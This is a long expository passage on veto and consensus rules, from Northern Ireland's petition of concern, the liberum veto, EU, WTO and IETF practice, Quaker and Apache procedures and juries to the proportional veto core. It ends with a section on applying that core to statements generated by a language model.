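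Professor Tonge told MPs that welfare reform was the most common target of petitions of concern (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). The DUP used petitions against 47 amendments to a welfare bill. Sinn Féin and the SDLP, both nationalist parties, then joined the Greens in using one to stop the bill itself. This dispute was mainly about policy, since poor people in both communities had a stake in the bill. Members also used petitions to block the punishment of three of five colleagues found guilty of misconduct.

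In November 2015, the Northern Ireland Assembly voted 53 to 52 in favour of same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked the motion. It would otherwise have passed, though changing the law would still have required a bill. Unionists as a community had little to lose from same-sex marriage, and the couples who had to wait were themselves a minority. The UK Parliament eventually legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland, with effect from 2020. It had also passed a revised welfare reform after the Assembly's parties reached a deal. In both cases, Parliament's power to legislate for Northern Ireland limited the harm from deadlock.

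The Assembly kept passing laws despite the veto. Alex Schwartz, a legal scholar whose 2014 research The Detail cites, found that it had passed 86 since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. Counting laws or petitions misses proposals that nobody made because they expected a veto, and any reassurance that the veto gave nationalists. Without the veto, nationalists might have refused to join the Assembly, so the alternative in 1998 may have been continued rule from London rather than local majority rule.

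Petitions became rare after the DUP fell below 30 seats in 2017. UK Parliament's *The Fourth Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2022) recorded none between July 2021 and January 2022. But ministers had another veto inside the Northern Ireland Executive, which they used six times between 2011 and 2016. The human rights organisation CAJ (2021) reported that DUP ministers had used it six times early in the term that began in 2020, and suggested that they might be using it as a substitute for petitions.

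The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* (2022) tightened the rules. The 30 signatures can no longer all come from one party, and 30 members must confirm the petition after a 14-day wait. Members also can't use petitions to block punishments for misconduct. Parliament meant to exclude motions with no legal effect too, but in January 2026 the Assembly still hadn't made the necessary rules. That month it accepted a petition against a non-binding motion on the European Union. In *O'Toole* (2026), the SDLP's leader in the Assembly called this an abuse of power.

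The requirement for a second party didn't prevent a more serious dispute in November 2026. Sinn Féin had proposed a bill requiring the education department to plan staffing for schools that teach in Irish. The DUP and the smaller Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) signed a petition against it. According to the politics website Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026), the DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a dispute over a parade. The UUP's leader argued that the bill duplicated existing work and cost too much. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reported that the bill fell on 24 November, although 43 of the 73 members present supported it.

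Language is closer to the veto's original purpose than welfare payments are. But it is hard to see what unionists would have lost beyond their share of the cost, whereas Irish-medium schools lost a promised plan. At a seminar described in Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026), Schwartz called the claimed harm to unionists "strained".

Schwartz also measured each party's power under the veto by calculating how often its votes could change a result. When a petition applies, the Alliance Party, which registers as neither unionist nor nationalist, loses about 41 percentage points of voting power, and only the DUP gains. These figures treat every combination of parties as equally likely, which is unrealistic in Northern Ireland. But the rules clearly disadvantage Alliance, because its members count towards the overall total and towards neither of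 the two groups whose support a bill needs.

### Making groups prove the harm

Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement that ended its war, gives vetoes to Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. A group can claim that a proposal threatens its "vital interest", and the claim goes first to conciliation and then to the Constitutional Court. Slugger O'Toole reports that the group must prove the measure would damage that interest. By contrast, Belgium lets a language group delay a bill but not block it permanently.

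Schwartz favours something similar for Northern Ireland. Petitions about flags, language or national identity would be presumed legitimate unless their opponents could show that the challenged proposal did no appreciable harm to another community. A fast-track panel might settle disputes. This would make it harder to block a welfare bill for ordinary political reasons, but unionists and nationalists would have to give up an assured veto and trust the panel to judge how badly a proposal might hurt them.

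Parties in Bosnia can easily avoid such a test, because two thirds of the representatives from either of the country's two regions can reject a law in parliament without proving any harm. Bosnia's group vetoes also leave out people who belong to none of the three groups. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia had discriminated against a Roma man and a Jewish man by barring them from standing for the presidency and the upper house. Simple majority rule would have avoided this discrimination, but at least one side probably wouldn't have accepted it in 1995.

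### Poland's liberum veto

Calhoun pointed to Poland as evidence that a country could survive even if every legislator had a veto. Under the *liberum veto*, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. A single deputy first broke up a session in 1652. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed no laws, often because of the veto. In the last three decades of that period, under Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any laws.

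With so many deputies holding a veto, even rare objections could wreck most sessions. A foreign government could also block a session by bribing a single deputy, a danger Hamilton had warned about.

Many nobles treasured the veto because it protected them from a powerful king, but it did not protect the peasants who worked their land. It also blocked taxes and a larger army, which the whole country may have needed as its neighbours grew stronger.

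Historians disagree about how much the veto contributed to the Polish state's collapse. In the nineteenth century, the Kraków school blamed Poland's own institutions, while Warsaw historians put more weight on foreign aggression and on the reforms that Poles had begun. Devastating wars and the power of great landowners had also weakened the country, and some of those landowners arranged the vetoes, so the veto may have been partly a symptom of the country's weakness.

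Polish nobles could get around the liberum veto by forming a confederation and holding a Sejm (parliament) that decided by majority. One such Sejm abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country. Abolishing the veto a century earlier might have given Poland time to build an army, or might have provoked an earlier invasion. Russia evidently thought the veto was useful, because it made Poland guarantee the veto in 1768.

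### Vetoes for states

The European Union offers a rare comparison of lawmaking before and after governments gave up vetoes. Until 1987, an informal agreement let any member government block most laws. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, a kind of supermajority rule, for many decisions about trade within the bloc. Within five years, members passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. Tsebelis attributes this to the new rule, but governments also wanted the market badly enough to give up their vetoes, and that may explain part of the progress.

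EU foreign policy still generally requires unanimity, so any member can veto sanctions. In 2022 Hungary used its veto to get pipeline deliveries exempted from an embargo on Russian oil. It has no coast and relied heavily on that oil, so the veto protected a country facing an unusually large loss. But the EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets also needed unanimous renewal every six months, so any member could threaten to release about €210 billion, even if the freeze did it no particular harm.

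In December 2025, the other governments removed that threat by using an emergency economic power, which requires only a qualified majority, to extend the freeze indefinitely. Leaders then agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. This is like Towns 1 and 2 building a project without asking Town 3 to pay. But backing the loan from the EU's long-term budget meant amending the budget rules, which still required unanimity, so the exemption didn't remove every veto.

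Letting members opt out of an agreement hasn't been enough to prevent vetoes at the World Trade Organization. In 2025 a few members blocked an electronic commerce agreement that would have bound only the countries that joined it. The countries that wanted to join were like the two towns that want a footpath between them but need the third town's permission. Opponents feared that such deals would let richer members set the agenda and weaken the consensus rule that protects poorer ones. That is a real interest, but it is less direct than the harm of having to obey a bad rule.

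The United States has used the same power to stop appointments to the WTO's appeals body, objecting that the judges had exceeded their authority. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The veto protected the United States from rulings it considered illegitimate, but also deprived smaller countries of a way to enforce the rules against larger ones. Some members have since set up a separate appeals system among themselves. If a majority had been able to appoint judges anyway, the United States might have ignored their rulings.

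Governments also worked by consensus during 13 years of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026, they finally agreed to start developing rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

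The countries this veto protected include some of the world's strongest military powers. Countries that fear attack with such weapons could not similarly veto their development, because work could continue by default. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, backed a resolution on the weapons by 166 votes to three.

Governments could have gone ahead without consensus, as they did with landmines. After talks in the same Geneva forum failed to produce a ban, supporters negotiated one elsewhere and signed it in 1997. A similar treaty on cluster bombs followed in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A majority could probably have produced a treaty on autonomous weapons sooner, but perhaps without the countries most able to build them. When such countries stay out of a treaty, it can be harder for other members to stay in. In 2025, Poland, Finland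 and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

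## How do organisations that work by consensus or consent reach decisions?

Governments at the Geneva talks could withhold consent without giving a good reason. Many voluntary organisations also work by consensus, but they usually expect someone who blocks a proposal to have a reason beyond disliking it. Their procedures differ mainly in which reasons count as good ones and who judges them.

### Quaker meetings

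Quakers have made decisions without voting for more than three hundred years. A British Quaker business meeting begins with silent worship, and members pause between contributions so that nobody rushes to reply. The clerk, who runs the meeting, drafts a minute recording what seems to be the shared view. Members can ask for changes, and the decision stands once the meeting accepts the minute. Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs* gives the meeting, not the clerk, the final say on the minute. It also advises clerks to be wary of revealing their own views and to let somebody else take over if they are deeply involved in the matter.

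Quakers can accept a decision without agreeing with it. Northern Yearly Meeting's *How We Do Business*, an American guide, defines unity as the belief of "all or nearly all those present" that the Spirit has led them to the decision. *Michael Sheeran* (2003), a set of notes on Sheeran's study of Quaker decisions, lists several ways to dissent. A member can disagree but choose not to stand in the way, ask the clerk to record their opposition, or declare that they are "unable to unite" with the others.

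Some meetings also let members who disagree with a decision stand aside instead of blocking it. According to *Friends Decision-Making and Clerking*, members who offer to stand aside must be willing to support the decision, and the meeting chooses whether to accept their offer. *Quaker Meeting* (2021) describes a meeting that ended a disruptive person's membership. Several members weren't ready to give up on him, so they stood aside and offered to worship with him elsewhere. To block the decision, they would have had to be absolutely clear that the Spirit required it. *Sceptical Cat isn't sure you read the sense of the meeting aright* (2019) notes that British Quakers may no longer officially recognise standing aside.

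New York Yearly Meeting's *General Business Procedures* says that if a Quaker meeting can't unite on a minute, the old policy remains and members drop or postpone the subject. Quakers therefore still give the status quo an advantage. They also believe they are seeking God's will together, which gives them a reason to yield to one another that a secular committee would lack even if it copied their silence and minutes.

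### Rough consensus among engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also avoids voting. Anyone can take part and there are no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a chair should recognise it.

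A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A will hear many objections, and asking about format B may bring even more. Resnick advises asking instead whether anybody can't live with A, and why. The group must then answer each objection by changing the proposal or explaining why a change isn't worthwhile. For example, somebody may object that protocol Y is more elegant than protocol X. Others may agree but reply that they already have a lot of code similar to X, and that Y is untested and might not work with other systems. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered the objection, there is rough consensus even if the objector remains unhappy.

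Rough consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. Suppose a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will cause congestion. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In Resnick's more controversial example, a few experts agree on a design, but one of them wants a more elegant algorithm in it. The others explain why they prefer the established one, and the objector recruits a hundred people to demand the change. If the newcomers add nothing to the argument, the chair can still find rough consensus for the original design.

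Instead of counting hands, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option, which helps them decide where to start the discussion. Resnick complains that some chairs treat the louder hum as the winning vote. He also rejects the kind of vote trading that Buchanan and Tullock thought could benefit both sides. If two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's design, the standard ends up with two flaws. Although a payment might make up for a town's lost income, it won't stop a network from becoming congested.

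Resnick thinks voting leads to worse technical results, but he bases this on experience and doesn't compare standards produced in different ways. His document is also advice that doesn't bind the IETF, whose older rules describe rough consensus as the group's "dominant view".

### Objections tied to aims or technical reasons

Sociocracy applies a similar idea to running whole organisations. The Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed it in the 1970s at his family's electrical company. People work in small groups called circles, each with its own aims. When someone presents a proposal, the others ask questions and then react one at a time, after which the proposer may revise the proposal. The facilitator then asks each member for objections. An objection counts if the member can explain how the proposal would hinder the circle's aims. The circle then tries to change the proposal to remove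 the problem. Members usually set a date to review the decision, which makes it easier to accept a proposal they have doubts about.

Whether an objection is valid depends on how the circle words its aims. Suppose the three towns form a circle to build projects that benefit every town. Town 3 can then object to B because it would lose a unit. But if the aim is to raise the region's total income, B serves that aim better than A or C, and Town 3's loss isn't a valid objection. The towns could then decide everything by consent and still let gains to some outweigh losses to others, because they accepted that trade-off when they chose the aim.

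The Apache Software Foundation, which supports free software projects, has different rules for different decisions. A change to a project's code normally needs three votes in favour and none against. A vote against is a veto that nobody can override, but it is invalid unless the voter gives a technical justification, such as a security flaw. Voters can also express weaker dissent, such as a vote of −0.9, which means that they really dislike an idea but won't stand in the way.

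At Apache, procedural questions need only a simple majority. A new release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against, and nobody can veto it. For some decisions, a member can also announce a plan and go ahead if nobody objects within a set time, such as three days, which Apache calls lazy consensus. These rules limit the harm one stubborn member can do, because the project can still release its software even if a vetoed change stays unresolved indefinitely.

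### Wikipedia's unresolved disputes

When Wikipedia editors can't settle a dispute, one of them can open a request for comment to invite others into the discussion. Wikipedia's policy is to judge consensus by the quality of the arguments instead of by counting votes. An editor who took no part in the discussion can then close it with a written summary of the result. In debates about deleting an article, an administrator decides and, according to *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), does so at their own discretion.

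MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes a study of about 7,000 requests from 2011 to 2017. Editors formally closed about 57%, and participants in roughly another 10% agreed so clearly that they didn't need a formal decision. The remaining 33% expired without resolution.

The researchers also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers and traced the failures to unclear or biased opening statements, long quarrels and a lack of interest from outsiders. Closers are also scarce, because they have to read all the arguments without pay. The 33% is therefore a poor measure of how often people reach a true deadlock, and it doesn't show how many of these disputes a vote would have settled. But a system that relies on somebody to weigh arguments can fail because too few people want the job.

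*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) found that some discussions on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, also remain inactive for long periods, and others end with no action.

### Who judges the objections?

An editor on Wikipedia's consensus talk page (2011) asked who was supposed to judge the quality of the arguments, because the policy didn't make this clear. Whoever judges this may be the real decision-maker, as a recent dispute at the IETF illustrates.

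The dispute concerned TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic. In 2025 a working group considered a draft standard that would let TLS use ML-KEM on its own. ML-KEM is meant to resist quantum computers, but opponents wanted people to combine it with an established method in case it had a weakness. The chairs declared consensus to adopt the draft. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) argued in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* that both their procedure and their conclusion were wrong. The IETF's steering group, the IESG (2025), replied under the same title. It found no procedural failure in how its managers had handled the matter, but declined to rule directly on the adoption.

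In February 2026 the chairs proposed publishing the draft, and by Bernstein's count 22 people objected. Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to treat one objection as blocking, and another participant replied, "Rough consensus is not veto-based." The Internet Architecture Board, which hears further appeals, also rejected a challenge from Bernstein. According to a statement quoted in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the board did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion in adopting the draft. In July 2026 a chair declared rough consensus to advance the draft. The chairs estimated that about seven in ten established participants and recognised experts were in favour, but added that numbers alone don't establish consensus.

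Opponents thought the extra protection had almost no downside, while supporters wanted to serve users who need ML-KEM by itself. No experiment could show which consideration should prevail, so the chairs had to judge whether the group had answered the objections. The architecture board then asked whether that judgement was within the chairs' discretion. The chairs largely decide cases like this, but they have to explain themselves, they need enough engineers who want to do the work, and they can't make any company use the finished standard.

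A Quaker clerk has less power, because the meeting can reject a draft minute on the spot. At Apache, a developer with a sound technical reason can veto what everyone else wants, although somebody may still have to judge the reason. The Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures* includes one project's rules, which let the chair declare a veto invalid if its reason is invalid.

Requiring reasons also favours people who can express their objections in the accepted terms. An engineer who fears that a change will ruin a small company has to find a technical fault in the change. This requirement is sensible when the question is whether a program works, but less so when the main question is who the change will harm.

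These organisations also prevent many conflicts by limiting who takes part. Sociocratic circles are small, and people who become Quakers usually accept the Quaker way of making decisions. At Apache Flink, a data-processing project, committers have access to all the code. People can become committers only by invitation and with the consensus of the management committee. Anyone who dislikes an Apache project's decisions can copy the code and start a rival project. Members of a town council have much less control over whom they work with, and residents can't easily leave.

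### What juries show about unanimity

Jurors can't choose one another or leave when discussions drag on. Courts have used both unanimous and non-unanimous verdicts. If a jury can't reach a verdict, it is "hung", and prosecutors may try the case again. In most of the United States, a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, which resembles Goodin and List's symmetrical supermajority rule.

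| Share of juries that were hung | Non-unanimous verdicts allowed | Unanimity required |
|---|---|---|
| Several US jurisdictions, 1950s | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Louisiana, before and after a change of rule | 4.6% | 4.4% |

The figures from the 1950s come from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of 3,576 trials, as summarised in *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002). In 42% of the hung juries, only one or two jurors had held out. If ten votes out of twelve had been enough, those juries would have reached a verdict, and the rate of hung juries under unanimity would have fallen from 5.6% to about 3.2%, close to the 3.1% observed under non-unanimous rules.

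Louisiana used to allow convictions by ten votes to two. Its voters ended this in 2018 for crimes committed from 2019 onwards, and in 2020 the US Supreme Court required unanimity in all the state's jury trials. The Times-Picayune's *Louisiana DAs warned unanimous verdicts would cause a slew of hung juries* (2024) compared nearly 2,000 earlier trials with 542 later ones from seven busy districts. The hung-jury rate barely changed, but the later trials included only 24 hung juries, so the figures can't rule out a rise of nearly two percentage points. Prosecutors may also have changed which cases went to trial by offering better plea deals.

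Hung-jury rates can depend much more on local conditions than on the voting rule. California required unanimity throughout the state, yet average rates from 1971 to 1973 ranged from about 5% in San Bernardino to 21% in Alameda County. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also found that courts define hung juries differently. Some count a jury as hung if it deadlocks on at least one charge, and others only if it deadlocks on all of them.

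A unanimous verdict may also hide disagreement. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, asked nearly 3,500 jurors what verdict they would have given alone. Over a third would have voted against their jury's decision, so some evidently gave way without changing their minds. For this reason, *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a blog post about the study, treats the hung-jury rate as a very poor guide to how often jurors still disagree when deliberations end.

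Lawyers in Louisiana thought unanimity had led to longer deliberations and perhaps to more compromise verdicts, such as convictions on a lesser charge. In Oregon in 1933, eleven jurors wanted to convict a hotel owner of first-degree murder and one refused, so they compromised on manslaughter. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia, public anger over the case led Oregon voters to adopt non-unanimous verdicts in 1934.

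Unanimity seems to give the minority a better hearing. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' review of earlier research found that juries required to be unanimous deliberated longer, and that their minority jurors were more satisfied with their part in the process. Juries that could decide by majority often stopped once they had enough votes. Some research of this kind uses mock juries, whose members know that nobody will go to prison.

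### Informal power and large assemblies

Longer discussions give people who can stay late an advantage over, for example, a parent who has to leave at nine. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, written in the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman argued that groups without formal leaders still have informal ones. In the women's liberation movement, friends who talked between meetings could settle matters in advance, while newcomers didn't know who held power or how to replace them. Freeman recommended explicit rules, clearly assigned tasks, rotating responsibilities and equal access to information.

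Freeman criticised a lack of structure, which can also affect groups that vote. Sociocracy's defined roles and Apache's published rules address much of her criticism, although friends can still plan together before a meeting. Cathy Levine replied to Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small, leaderless groups let women work together without copying the hierarchies they opposed.

Activists tried consensus on a much larger scale at Occupy Wall Street in 2011. Anyone who came to a park in New York could join the general assembly, which sometimes drew hundreds of people. Facilitators asked for concerns and then for "blocks", which people were supposed to reserve for fundamental objections. If someone still blocked a proposal, it could pass with 90% support. Meetings could last hours, and newcomers had as much say as the people who would have to carry out the decision. L. A. Kauffman, an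 organiser and historian of protest movements, called consensus unwieldy and ineffective in *The Theology of Consensus* (2015).

The anthropologist David Graeber, who helped to start Occupy, defended consensus as a set of principles that groups can adapt. He argued that a movement with no means of forcing people to obey has to win over its dissenters anyway, and that smaller groups can make most of the decisions. His argument is convincing for a march, because anyone who dislikes the plan can stay at home, but less convincing for spending shared money, where one person's refusal can hold up everybody else's work. Both sides rely heavily on the experiences of committed activists, so we learn little about people who gave up after one or two meetings.

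## Can veto power be shared in proportion to numbers?

One person can hold up a whole assembly when every proposal needs that person's agreement. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller suggested voting by veto, which gives everybody a veto but always produces a decision. Each member submits a proposal and the group adds the status quo, so n people have n + 1 options. The members then take turns to strike out one option each, and the group adopts the one left. Nobody can end up with the option they like least (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020, *Computing the proportional veto core*).

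The three towns have four options, so one is left after each town strikes one. Town 1 strikes Q, its worst option. Town 2 strikes C, its worst of the remaining three, and Town 3 strikes B. That leaves A, and the result would be the same whatever order the towns went in.

The procedure also makes holding out harder. Suppose Town 1 replaces B with a version that includes payments to Town 3, so that the towns gain 8, 7 and 2. If each town strikes its worst remaining option, this version wins. Under a unanimity rule, Town 3 could refuse it and demand more. Under the veto procedure, if Town 3 uses its one veto against this version, the other two will strike Q and C, leaving A, and Town 3 will gain 1 instead of 2.

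People can still gain by striking strategically. Suppose Ann ranks three options x, y, z and Bob ranks them y, x, z. If Ann goes first and strikes z, her last choice, Bob will strike x and y will win. If she strikes y instead, Bob has to use his veto on z, and Ann gets x.

### The proportional veto core

Voting by veto needs exactly one more option than there are voters, and the result can depend on who goes first. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin removed both limitations by giving vetoes to groups in proportion to their size. A coalition T, which can be any set of the n voters, blocks option c if all its members prefer to c more than a fraction

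1 − |T|/n

of the options, where |T| is the number of people in T. The options that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core. Northern Ireland's petition of concern gave special protection to two communities named in advance, but here any set of people can use a veto if their rankings agree.

| Towns in the coalition | Share of options they must all prefer | Number out of four |
|---|---|---|
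| 1 | More than 2/3 | 3 |
| 2 | More than 1/3 | 2 |
| 3 | More than 0 | 1 |

A single town can therefore block only its worst option. Town 1 blocks Q and Town 3 blocks B. Towns 1 and 2 together block C, because they both prefer A and B to it. No town or group of towns can block A, because no town ranks it last, Towns 1 and 2 agree on only one option they prefer to it, and neither agrees with Town 3 on any such option. The core is therefore {A}.

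Every option in the core is Pareto-optimal among the listed options. This follows from the bottom row of the table, since the coalition of all voters blocks c if everybody prefers another listed option to it. Unlisted options have no effect, so the core can yield A even though B with suitable payments would be better for all three towns.

Moulin proved that the core is never empty. When there are n + 1 options, the proof follows from Mueller's procedure. Suppose option a survives the striking, and all k members of some coalition prefer every option in a set S to a. Each member struck an option while a was still available, so each struck one they liked less than a. Those k options can't be in S, and neither can a, which leaves at most n − k options for S. To block a, the coalition would need S to contain more than (1 − k/n)(n + 1) options. That number is never below n − k, so no coalition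 can block a.

For other numbers of options, Moulin gave each voter several veto tokens and made several copies of each option. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) notes that the core consists of exactly the options that can win this way under some order of voting. Ianovski and Kondratev proposed a version called veto by consumption, which has no voting order. Each option starts as one portion, and all voters eat their worst remaining option at the same time and speed. The last option to disappear wins. In the towns example, Towns 1 and 2 finish Q after half a unit of time and move on to C, while Town 3 eats B. C and B both run out after one unit, so A wins.

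Moulin also showed that if a rule treats voters alike and gives coalitions enough vetoes to shrink the core any further, it can't guarantee that at least one option survives. Even so, the core often leaves many options to choose from. Ianovski and Kondratev found that when many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains half the options on average.

### What 30% of the voters can stop

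Under majority rule, Towns 1 and 2 get B and Town 3's vote makes no difference. Ianovski and Kondratev illustrate the same contrast with 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority picks a. But the 40 can block a because they prefer two thirds of the options to it, which is above the 60% threshold for a group of their size. Everybody prefers b to c, so c is blocked too and only b is left. If the options are meeting times, b is probably the better choice, because nearly everyone could attend. If they are candidates for president, Ianovski and Kondratev see a good case for a, because 60% of the public would keep opposing b.

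A minority of 30% can block an option if its members all prefer more than 70% of the options to it. With ten options, the minority can block the two that its members agree are the worst, and with a hundred it can block the 29 they agree are the worst. With three options, it can't block any.

This minority can't insist on its favourite or stop an option that its members rank in the middle. If its members dislike different options, they can block only what smaller groups among them could block. The minority also has no special power to keep the status quo, which is just another option. Of the ten fishing villages, nine want to limit catches. If the only alternative is no limit, the tenth village can't block the limit, while the other nine can block having none. The proportional veto core avoids the main objection to unanimity by giving up the guarantee that nobody will lose from a change.

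### Who writes the list?

With only two options, a coalition needs more than half the voters to block either, so the core follows simple majority rule. If B and Q are the only options, the core is {B}, and Town 3 loses the protection it had when A and C were available.

Adding options can be just as damaging. Suppose somebody adds a fifth option, a project that all three towns rank last. A town acting alone can now block an option only if it prefers the other four. Town 3 can block the new project but no longer B, which it ranks fourth, so the core grows to {A, B}. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give an example in which adding an option that everyone ranks last expands the core from one option to three. Veto by consumption avoids this problem because all the voters eat the last-ranked option together, then start on the rest as if it had never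 been there.

It doesn't prevent subtler tricks. For example, Town 1 could add B−, a slightly smaller version of B that gives the towns 9, 7 and −0.9.

| Options listed | Core |
|---|---|
| Q and B | B |
| Q, A, B and C | A |
| Q, A, B, C and a project everyone hates | A and B |
| Q, A, B, C and B− | B− |

Town 3 can block B but not B−. Towns 1 and 2 can now block A, because they prefer both versions of B to A, and two of the five options make up more than a third of the list. The core is therefore {B−}, and Town 3 loses 0.9 instead of gaining 1. Town 3 could respond by adding a second version of C, which would bring A back into the core alongside B−. But the result would then depend on who is better at inventing variations, so a group that uses the core needs a fair way to draw up the list.

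The core can also choose something with almost no support. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes an election in which everybody ranks the same option second to last, and each of the other options comes last on exactly one ballot. With 100 voters and 101 options, each voter blocks their last choice, so only the option that everybody ranked second to last survives. It would lose a head-to-head vote against any other option by 99 to 1. A group that needs a settlement everyone can tolerate might accept this result. But the core is defined using only rankings, so a voter may block an option they find perfectly acceptable.

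### Trading protection against majority power

One response is to ask people which options they approve of. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show why turning approvals into rankings doesn't work. Suppose there are four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three voters. One approves of *b* and *c*, one of *b* and *d*, and one of *c* and *d*. If we break ties by ranking option *a* third on every ballot, then *b*, *c* and *d* each come last on one ballot, and the core contains only *a*, which nobody approves of.

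An alternative gives more protection to voters who approve of more options. If everyone in a group approves of at least half the options, and the group contains more than half the voters, at least one of its members should approve of the winner. In general, when each member approves of at least a fraction s of the options, the group needs more than a fraction 1 − s of the voters, and no rule can guarantee this with a lower threshold. Choosing the option with the most approvals guarantees it only to groups with more than a fraction 1/(1 + s) of the voters, which is two thirds when s is one half. Halpern and colleagues found a way of weighting the approvals that achieves the best possible guarantee for every s at once. The members of a group can get this protection without approving of the same options.

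Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, offer a range of rules between majority power and minority protection. Each voter gives one point to each of their k favourite options and then casts k vetoes. Each veto takes a point from the voter's worst remaining option. If that option has no points left, it is eliminated and the veto moves to the voter's next-worst option. When k equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the options in the proportional veto core.

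Protecting minorities in this way can make the result worse for voters overall. Kizilkaya and Kempe suppose that each voter prefers options closer to their own position, and divide the voters' total distance from the winner by their total distance from the best option. The last column below gives the largest possible ratio when there are four options.

| k | Winner for the three towns | Worst-case ratio |
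|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 3 |
| 2 | A and B tie | 5 |
| 3 | A | 7 |
| 4 | A | 7 |

These ratios describe the worst possible elections, so they may be much smaller in a typical election. But somebody still has to choose k, and for the towns that choice determines whether Town 3 can stop B.

Another flaw of the rule with k = 1 is that an option nobody ranks first has no weight. Suppose Ann ranks four options x, a, b, y and Bob ranks them y, a, b, x. Both prefer a to b, but a has no first places, so b stays in this version of the core. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, solves this by adding a tiny amount to every option's weight. Ann and Bob can then block b together. If the addition is small enough, given the number of voters, the worst-case ratio doesn't rise.

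*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the idea to decisions with several parts. It gives the example of a university department adopting ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. Everyone has to follow all ten, so a group may care more about keeping out rules it can't stand than about getting its favourite one in. Aziz and colleagues let groups exclude a share of the options they jointly dislike, and prove that a suitable set always exists. One way to find one is to pick an option from the ordinary core, remove it from the list and repeat. Checking whether a given set is suitable is much harder, and may become impractical with many voters and options.

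*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) applies vetoes to a complete ranking, such as a list of repairs in order of priority. Every repair has to appear somewhere on the list, so a coalition can object only to how high a repair is ranked. Its power to object is strongest for first place and weakens further down.

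### Finding common ground among endless statements

A language model, an AI system that produces text, can write a very long list of options. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, uses such a model to draft statements that a group might agree on. It produces 16 drafts, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the winner. It does this four times, then asks the members to rank the four winners. Both stages use the Schulze rule, which always picks the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one.

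Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze rule is wrong for finding common ground, because a slim majority can override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues had found that minority opinions influenced the final statements, but Chooi and colleagues reply that this was true only on average, and they want a guarantee for every discussion. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and 51% prefer the insult, the Schulze rule selects it. Under the proportional veto core, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer all 99 neutral statements to it.

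To apply the core to an unlimited number of statements, Chooi and colleagues measure a set of statements by how often the model would produce one of them. They also add a margin ε, so a coalition can block a statement only if it prefers more than 1 − |T|/n + ε of what the model would write. With a margin of 0.05, a 30% minority would need to prefer more than 75%. Their method draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random to remove the statement they like least, until only one remains.

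The numbers of statements and answers needed grow roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many. They don't depend on population size, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the proof's formula gives about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to find the worst of them all. So in practice, a group would need smaller samples or a model that predicts people's answers.

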